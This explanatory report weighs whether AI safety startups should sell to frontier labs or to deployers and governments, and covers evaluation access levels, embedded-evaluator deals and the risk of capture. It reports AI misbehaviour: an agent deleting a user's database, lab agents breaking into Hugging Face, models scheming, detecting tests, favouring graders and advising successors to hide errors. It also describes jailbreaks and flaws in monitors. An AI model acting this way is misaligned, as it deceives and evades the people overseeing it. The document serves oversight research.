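# Whether AI safety startups should sell to frontier labs or to deployers and governments

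## What do AI safety startups sell, and who buys it?

An AI safety startup is a young for-profit company that sells products or services for reducing risks from AI systems. The risks range from a customer-service chatbot that leaks private data to a highly capable model that works against the people who built it.

AI safety startups sell mainly to frontier labs and deployers. Frontier labs train the most capable general AI models; the best known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Deployers are organisations that use someone else's model in their own products or operations, such as banks, hospitals and tax offices. Safety startups also sell to insurers that cover losses from AI, and to governments, which both use AI and write rules for it.

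A small startup can rarely serve labs, deployers and governments all at once, and founders disagree about where to begin. They disagree partly about money, since there are few labs and many deployers, and partly about leverage, meaning the power to change how a company trains, tests, uses or releases a dangerous model.

### The products

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The customer gets scores and a written report. Anyone with an account can test a released model through its API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests, but testing an unreleased model requires the lab's consent. When METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model), a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning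 a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for the software in which the model runs as an agent, and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. Some testers start before the final checkpoint. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates.

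Vals, founded in 2024, is a more commercial evaluation company. It writes tests in law, finance and software development and keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. According to Inc. Russia, model developers pay for the tests, and other companies use the results to decide which model to buy. Vals also runs a separate programme for US federal agencies.

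In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model break its own rules, and the customer gets a list of the attacks that worked. An attacker needs little more than an ordinary user's access, so a startup can sell the service to both labs and deployers. The startup Alice attacks models for Anthropic, Google and the model developer Cohere. It raised $140 million in August 2026 at a disputed valuation, according to Cristian Dina's *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'* (2026). Checking that a vulnerability has been fixed can be harder than finding it. The UK government's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken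 state of government evals* (2026).

Interpretability tools analyse the numbers inside a model while it works, to try to explain why it produced a given output. They need the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) or at least its internal signals. Labs have these for their own models, and so does anyone who runs an openly published model, but a deployer that rents a closed model through an API does not. Goodfire, the best-known startup in this field, agreed in November 2026 to place researchers at OpenAI to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), points out that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

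An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Agent monitoring software watches those actions and flags or blocks harmful ones. It works from the agent's logs, which the deployer usually holds, and can work without the model's weights. Labs also need monitoring because they use their own unreleased models for internal work. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, offers a monitor called Watcher. The company is also sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, under an agreement described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

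Guardrails are filters and rules placed around a model. Some screen its inputs and outputs; others restrict an agent to a list of actions that the developer has approved for each situation. The supplier needs access to the application but not to the model's internals.

In an audit, an outsider checks a company's practices against a standard. Certification is public recognition that the company passed. The auditor mostly needs documents, staff to question and some chance to run tests. A startup can sell software that tracks the paperwork and charge separately for the human inspection.

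So a startup's choice of product largely determines its choice of customer. A startup that studies checkpoints during training has to work with a lab or train models itself, while one that sells guardrails can build a business without dealing with labs.

### The customers

| Customer | What it wants | How many buyers | What it can let a supplier see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Tests of new models, attacks on safeguards, insight into training, an outside opinion that others will believe | Roughly a dozen | Unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff, within limits the lab sets |
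| Enterprises and other deployers | Agents that do not leak data or damage systems, and proof of this for customers and regulators | Very many; no reliable count | Prompts, agent logs, connected tools and real failures, but seldom the inside of a closed model |
| Insurers | A way to price AI risks and tell careful policyholders from careless ones | Unclear; the market is young | Applications, claims and whatever policyholders disclose |
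| Governments | Tests of dangerous abilities before release, and safe systems for their own use | A few specialist institutes, and many agencies that use AI | Their own systems, plus any model a lab agrees to share |

The figure of a dozen labs is uncertain. It comes from Sacra's company profile *AfterQuery serves frontier labs and tech giants*, which puts the 2024 revenue of Surge, a supplier of training data, at about $1.2 billion from roughly 12 frontier labs. If that is right, a handful of buyers can support a very large business. But labs have an obvious reason to pay for training data, because it makes their models more capable, so Surge's revenue is no guide to what they would spend on safety.

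Deployers can show a supplier what goes wrong when an agent works with a real company's files and employees, which labs see less of. Insurers need that kind of evidence to price losses. BlueDot Stories' podcast episode *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?* features two former Bank of America analysts who founded Exona Labs to help insurers with this pricing. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models before release because the labs let them, so a government contract does not automatically give a startup access to the most dangerous models. Transformer complained in April 2026 that the labs also had no obligation to act on the test results.

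### The dispute and its short history

The case for selling to labs is that they decide how to train a model, which tests it must pass and when to release it. A tool that improves one of those decisions improves the model for everyone who later uses it, which a tool sold to a deployer can't do. A lab may also use a model internally for months before anyone outside has access, so some of the most serious dangers might arise before there are any deployers.

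The case for selling to deployers and governments is that labs are too few and too powerful to be good customers. A startup that depends on three lab contracts can hardly risk annoying any of those labs, and a lab may build the tool itself. Most organisations that use AI are not labs, and they need protection now. A startup that serves them can fund its growth from those sales and stay independent.

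*Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, which Eric Ho wrote in late 2023, already contained both arguments in its list of businesses that might help keep AI under control. Ho had co-founded a recruiting company, RippleMatch, but left because he was concerned about catastrophic risk, and he later ran Goodfire. He reported that frontier labs had substantial demand for red-teaming, and thought that red-teaming, evaluations and data labelling (paying people to write or grade examples for training) covered what labs wanted to buy. He called this a small market in which each customer might be worth a lot. He guessed that larger sums would come from risk and compliance budgets, which he expected to reach a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of all AI spending, as in finance and cybersecurity. He conceded that most of what companies would want to monitor was mundane.

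Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, replied in the comments with an early warning about mission drift, a company's gradual move from work that reduces risk to work that merely sells better. In his example, a company sets out to evaluate the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. It soon finds that only a few organisations build such models, while many customers with weaker systems would pay well for tests of their own applications. The company shifts towards those customers through steps that each seem reasonable at the time.

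*Can startups be impactful in AI safety* (September 2024), a post about a pilot programme run by the research group Apart Research with several partners, tried to identify which companies would avoid this. Their profit incentive should align completely with safety, they should have the technical depth to shape how advanced AI is deployed, and they should not compete with the labs. Few businesses of any kind could meet a standard of complete alignment between profit and purpose.

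In *AI Safety as a YC Startup* (2025), Lukas Petersson wrote that customers in this field are often researchers or government employees. He co-founded Andon Labs, which went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator and sold mainly to researchers. He liked them as customers, but there were not many, and the academics among them had little money. Y Combinator tells founders that a hundred passionate users are worth more than a million lukewarm ones, but Petersson noted that this advice assumes the hundred will later become many more. His answer was to charge more, which Y Combinator also advises, since a buyer with no alternative supplier will at least haggle before leaving.

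Hobbhahn once warned about for-profit safety work, but by 2026 he was leading a company that does it. He published *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) as the company, Apollo Research, became a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. He uses AGI to mean systems that can carry out AI safety research on their own, including projects that would take an expert six months or more. He says incentives changed in late 2024, when researchers began to see mild versions of failures that had until then been theoretical, such as models scheming against instructions. Ordinary customers have since met some of these failures, as when a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a user's database. Buyers therefore had a reason to pay for some of the work that safety researchers cared about. Hobbhahn still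 places the "biggest lever" at the companies building AGI, but he judges them too small a market and thinks a startup serving them may get pulled towards enterprise products with little bearing on extreme risk. His case depends on transfer, meaning how much solving today's paid-for problems also helps with the gravest risks from later systems.

BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* (2026) leans further towards deployers. BlueDot trains people for careers in AI safety and helps some of them start companies. In the post, Josh Landes and Lysander Mawby compare AI to a card-payment network, where banks are only one of several places to stop fraud. They argue that most deployment happens outside labs, though they give no figure. The claim is very likely true if one counts organisations, but that count does not show where the danger lies.

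The two essays differ less than their emphases suggest. BlueDot's list of products includes interpretability and evaluation tools for labs, and Apollo's monitoring is meant for many kinds of buyers. They disagree about how much a company gives up when it follows enterprise demand. Hobbhahn counts the resulting drift from the original mission among the main ways a safety company can fail, whereas BlueDot suggests that drift is often healthy because the original mission may have been wrong. There isn't much evidence yet for either view, and Hobbhahn says that nobody has verified his thesis in practice. Every author in this history had also founded a safety company, was about to, or helped others to do so.

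### Why investors want a large market

Market size comes up often because a venture fund buys shares in many young companies, expects most to return little or nothing, and relies on one or two large successes to pay for the rest.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten companies and wants to turn its $100 million into $300 million. If one company has to produce the entire $300 million and the fund owns a fifth of it, that company must become worth $1.5 billion. At a valuation of ten times annual revenue, it needs $150 million a year in sales. If it sold to twelve labs, each would have to pay $12.5 million a year, and losing two would cut revenue by a sixth. Three thousand enterprises could provide the same revenue at $50,000 each, and losing two would make little difference.

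A business that earned a steady $5 million a year from labs might do excellent safety work and still be a failed investment for such a fund. Hobbhahn makes the same point about research that is profitable only on a small scale, and suggests doing it in a nonprofit, a consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation.

Founders accept the condition because the sums are so large. BlueDot puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025 and says one company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest funders of AI safety give away in a year. Safety founders usually point to computer security to persuade investors that the market will be big enough. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* (2025) values that industry at $300 billion, and Hobbhahn reckons it at 5 to 10 per cent of the IT market. The comparison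 is reasonable but proves little, because companies began to spend heavily on security after years of expensive breaches. Hobbhahn also acknowledges that the AI safety market could be much smaller if the technical problems prove easy.

### The nonprofits in the same market

Several leading evaluators have no investors to satisfy. Of the four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), METR and Transluce are nonprofits, Apollo Research is a public benefit corporation, and Goodfire is a venture-backed startup. All four will place staff inside OpenAI or work with its internal records, but they have different incentives to please it.

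Nonprofits also affect what startups can charge. Ho warned in 2023 that any evaluation business would compete with nonprofits that offered the service free. The website that carries *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), by the nonprofit Transluce, also presents Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Hobbhahn thinks a for-profit company could equally well have built Docent.

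Nonprofits don't answer to investors, but they depend on a small number of donors. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) cites the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022. Still, a nonprofit can focus on twelve labs for years without having to justify the small number to anyone. How METR or Transluce treats a lab is therefore weak evidence of how a company with shareholders would treat it.

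## What access and influence does working for a frontier lab bring?

A safety startup that works for a frontier lab hopes that its agreement will give it access to models and records that almost nobody else can see, that it will find problems using this access, and that its findings will change how the lab trains, guards or releases a model. A startup that gets only the access has a customer, perhaps a good one, but no influence over what the lab does.

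Until recently, the evidence was weak even for the first link. There is now much more, because Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in the autumn of 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though on very different terms. Evidence about the last link is still thin.

### Levels of access

Access can mean anything from an ordinary account to a desk in the lab's office. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into what an evaluator can do with the model, what the lab tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

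With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its outputs but can't inspect its internals. A lab can still offer evaluators far more than the public gets. It can share a model before release, show its raw chain of thought, switch off the classifiers that screen requests and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. When the public version refuses a request, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or is only declining to show it. Testing a helpful-only version mostly resolves this. Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

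With grey-box access, an evaluator can see part of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model would give a harmful one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, whereas someone with the log-probabilities can see the risk from a single attempt. Grey-box evaluators may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

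White-box access lets an evaluator see and alter all of the model's internal signals. For example, the evaluator can look for internal patterns that accompany lying and check whether they appear when the model claims to be honest. Labs worry most about this kind of access because someone with it might reconstruct part of a secret design or even recover the weights. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

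Time is often the tightest limit on outside evaluators. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. A lab also can't make up for a shortage of one kind of access by providing more of another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find from outside the model, even with the entire training dataset.

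Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. They suggest AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with a big jump in ability, and AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, when the decision to deploy depends on the result. These levels are for testing what a model can do. An evaluator who wants to judge how a lab behaves also needs records of training and internal use, and conversations with staff.

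| Access | What the evaluator gets | Risks an evaluator can find | What an evaluator may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, with its safeguards on | Everyday failures and attacks open to any user | Abilities behind the safeguards, and anything that happened before release |
| Pre-release model | A release candidate, sometimes with visible reasoning and safeguards off | Dangerous abilities before the public has them, and some deceptive reasoning | Rare behaviour, backdoors, and conduct that changes when the model suspects a test |
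| Model internals | Log-probabilities, internal signals, fine-tuning | Latent abilities, hidden triggers, internal signs of deception | How the lab itself uses and supervises the model |
| Early checkpoints and training records | Saved versions, training data, rewards, transcripts of training runs | When bad behaviour first appeared, and what training encouraged it | Runs outside the agreed scope |
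| Employee-like access | Internal tools, monitoring records, incident files, staff | Misbehaviour during internal deployment, gaps in monitoring, neglected procedures | Whatever the lab excludes, and whatever a small team has no time to read |

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

The last two rows matter largely because models can do harm before they are released. In July 2026, for example, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the case to argue for access throughout development, because the problem arose too early for any test of a final checkpoint to have caught it.

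Apollo gives timing as one reason why such tests fall short. A misaligned model might do serious damage during internal deployment, before an outsider receives the release candidate, perhaps by starting copies of itself that the lab doesn't control or by tampering with the training of its successor. Another reason is that much of the risk lies in the lab's procedures, and testers can't learn by questioning the model whether the lab's monitors cover every internal use or how staff respond to an alarm.

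The last reason is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may behave better than usual. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. Apollo gave the model reason to believe that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, so an evaluator with only the answers would have reported a clean result. But Apollo also had the model's reasoning, and in 52 per cent of these samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. It found none in the comparison samples.

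Training records also give an idea of what to fix. Labs use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users, or even OpenAI's leaders, had asked for as this training went on. Only someone who can compare several checkpoints can see such a trend. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also described GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions during training that advised later versions to hide errors from the user.

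Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in showing that embedded evaluators are needed. But in January 2025, well before any lab had offered to host its staff, METR published much the same argument about danger before deployment. The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to dismiss.

### What Anthropic agreed with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

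Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and details of model architecture from the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the architecture exception to a fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work with other companies. It adds that Anthropic will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps its embedded team's work hidden from its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

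METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the other two tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

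These terms are strong, but a right to publish is worth less if the redactions are heavy. A separate METR study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a relevant example. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

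Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. The second reason is a respectable safety argument, but a lab can apply it to almost any detailed finding about its research. The study began well before the embedded arrangement, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction rights under that arrangement.

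### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced the first phase on 16 November and chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for it. The company linked this phase to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement that six companies signed in September.

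ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI would provide to assessors. They could get source code and saved versions of models, the data behind training and tests, and technical documents. They could also examine the company's monitoring systems and talk to the researchers and engineers involved. OpenAI said the access would depend on the evaluation, so no assessor gets all of it for every purpose.

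Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo is to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, with a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if a conclusion rests on it, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal limits what readers can check.

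A stricter rule covers what employees say. Apollo can publish information from conversations with them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This gives OpenAI a good deal of control over unwelcome remarks, but if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints and examine training transcripts and monitoring records. There is only preliminary agreement on a broader assessment of monitoring. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's debugging work is mainly for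 OpenAI's staff, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

| Agreement | Duration | Scope | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | No end date announced | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company, with six METR staff | No veto; redactions in narrow categories; METR may object publicly | METR accepts none |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four months | Four claims about subversion, with six Apollo staff; selected models and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material but not merely unfavourable findings | Not published |
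| OpenAI and Goodfire | No length announced | Internal workings of models during training, debugging and alignment | Some findings as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Not published |
| OpenAI and METR | No length announced | One large training run; a second assessment still under discussion | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | METR accepts none |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with a follow-on of about eight intended | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Not published |

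According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI's general policy is to offer all outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credit towards the cost of running its models. Some assessors decline it, and the company says payment never depends on the result.

Critics quickly compared the terms with Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She thought interviews mattered because employees can tell evaluators what they have overlooked. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo must involve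 OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

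METR had proposed a more demanding standard in October. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted evaluators of unreleased models to ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studied similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than its proposal. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine is not neutral, but OpenAI's footnote supports its account on this point.

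The critics are right about the pledge. An assessor who may speak only to people on a list, and only about one training run, is not employee-like in any ordinary sense. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which may be a more serious omission. He still welcomes the programme because the investigations are useful and nobody forced OpenAI to accept them.

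It is also a large improvement on what assessors had before. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required outside testers to get written approval for any publication. They also treated as confidential the outputs of unreleased models and anything the tester created or discovered by using them. A tester who found a serious flaw in an unreleased model could therefore publish it only with OpenAI's consent. METR still needed that consent for its GPT-5.6 Sol post in June 2026. Five months later, Apollo had a promise that bad news alone would not be grounds for redaction.

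Outside investigators can have generous access but too little time to use it, so a lab can give three people an enormous archive with little risk that they will read it all. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had two days on site at first and six in the end. It had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

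### What labs have changed after outside findings

Evaluators have clearly produced findings, but it is harder to show that a lab changed its behavior because of them, partly because the lab usually controls the only account of its decisions.

One of the better documented cases is the outside review of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods instead. OpenAI says their recommendations over several weeks changed the final procedure, and it published its reasons for rejecting the ones it didn't adopt. METR published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Together, these accounts are solid evidence that the reviewers influenced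 a safety test, but OpenAI does not credit them with changing the model or the decision to release it.

There is more direct evidence that government testing has changed safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that American and British government institutes found weaknesses in the company's products and that working with them led to stronger protections. Neither institute had to sell OpenAI anything to get access. The examples are specific enough to be credible, though OpenAI benefits from publishing them. The British institute was later unable to properly test OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5, which is a reason to want confirmation from the testers who found the weakness.

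Apollo's joint research with OpenAI is the most relevant case for the companies in this market. The research was on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The two organisations built tests and counted covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against deception before acting, and OpenAI reported about thirty times fewer covert actions afterwards.

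Apollo Research was more guarded. Some serious misbehaviour remained, including rare cases in which a model invented new principles or badly misrepresented the ones it had. The models had also become more likely to say in their reasoning that they were being tested, with the rate rising from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent of samples for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. Part of the improvement might therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested. The study shows that an outside evaluator can help design and test a training method inside a lab, which is earlier and deeper involvement than most suppliers get, but it does not establish that the work made a released model safer.

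Outside researchers have also found weaknesses in the systems labs use to monitor their own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

METR's reviews of Anthropic test whether a lab will act on a judgement it may not like. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic had let an outsider read the material and say publicly that the argument was inadequate, which few companies would do. This is good evidence that METR is free to publish criticism, but it does not show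 that the criticism changed Anthropic's decisions.

The November study of Anthropic's pace may have more effect. McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions and promised an analysis by the company and new steps on safety and security. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than McCandlish, judging that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Whether Anthropic comes to agree with her, and what it then does, will be a much better test of METR's influence than a courteous reply.

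None of these cases shows an outside finding stopping or delaying a release. This may never have happened, or labs may prefer announcing a fix to admitting that an outsider forced a delay. Goodfire's influence at OpenAI will be especially hard to judge. Its findings go straight to the people who train the models, who could act on them quickly. But if a researcher changes a training run on Goodfire's advice, the public may never hear of it, or be able to tell whether OpenAI would have noticed the problem anyway.

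### Whether access requires a sale

METR, the organisation with the deepest access to Anthropic, is a nonprofit that accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although labs give it access and let it use their models for free. It gained its current level of access gradually. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk in 2025. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating lab shared its most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote private reports first, and the labs approved which of the non-public information it could disclose. Over about a year, METR built a record of keeping the labs' secrets and criticising them without losing their cooperation.

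Other outsiders have received unusual access without selling anything. In an August 2026 pilot, Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford choose their own questions and study data on how people use its models, with privacy protections.

Anthropic's criteria for embedded evaluators come close to ruling out a conventional supplier. The company asks for deep expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong when a model fakes good behaviour. It also requires independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Clubic describes the independence requirement as holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes a stricter rule, that evaluators must not receive funding from the company.

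Under the stricter version, any paid contract with Anthropic might disqualify a startup. Under the looser one, the startup could take some of Anthropic's money, provided it could survive without it. A startup that earned most of its revenue from Anthropic would fail under either version. The wider programme does not exclude commercial firms, since Punto Informatico names the consultancy Accenture and the AI company Faculty among the evaluators Anthropic has approached.

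OpenAI has no such bar, as far as its announced terms show. It let in two for-profit companies, Apollo and Goodfire, and had reportedly considered buying Goodfire. In Apollo's case, years of joint research probably mattered more than any paid work. Goodfire is the better example of a product winning access, because OpenAI wants its platform as well as its opinion. A startup whose tool makes training easier to understand has something to offer that a well-regarded critic doesn't.

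Neither payment nor reputation guarantees continued access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. At OpenAI, Transluce's second visit is only intended, and METR's second assessment still needs an agreed scope.

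METR can work on these terms because donors fund it. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A startup that wants the same freedom needs income that doesn't come from the lab it examines, so unless it finds donors, it has to sell to other customers.

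## How can dependence on a lab distort the work?

A startup with no donors or other customers depends on fees from the labs whose models it examines. This dependence can lead even honest staff to soften an uncertain finding, accept a narrower question than they wanted, or switch from testing to work the lab will pay more for. These are all forms of capture, in which a supplier's judgement shifts towards the interests of the company it depends on.

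A supplier's dependence on a lab does the most damage when people other than the lab rely on the result. A lab that buys software to catch its own misbehaving agents wants the software to work, so the supplier gains little by hiding the software's failures. But when a lab buys an assessment to show to regulators, customers and journalists, it benefits from a favourable answer even if that answer is wrong.

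### Fear of losing the next contract

Suppose a startup finds behaviour in a model that it could fairly describe as either "concerning" or "inconclusive", and the lab will decide next month whether to hire the startup again. The startup's managers can guess that the lab would prefer "inconclusive", so nobody at the lab has to ask for it. After a few such reports, choosing the milder word becomes a habit. A lab can also get lenient reports by rehiring the suppliers that gave it the least trouble, even if none of them changed their judgements to please it.

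CNBC (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks whether an auditor will lose business after an unfavourable report. There is no well-documented case of an AI evaluator softening a finding for this reason, but neither the evaluator nor the lab would want to reveal one. The best causal evidence comes from factories in western India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose its own auditor, negotiated the price and paid the bill. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and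 Regulatory Compliance in India*. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different auditing system in a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system, and the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

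Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, but 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the plant neither chose nor paid them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Plants in the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

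Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

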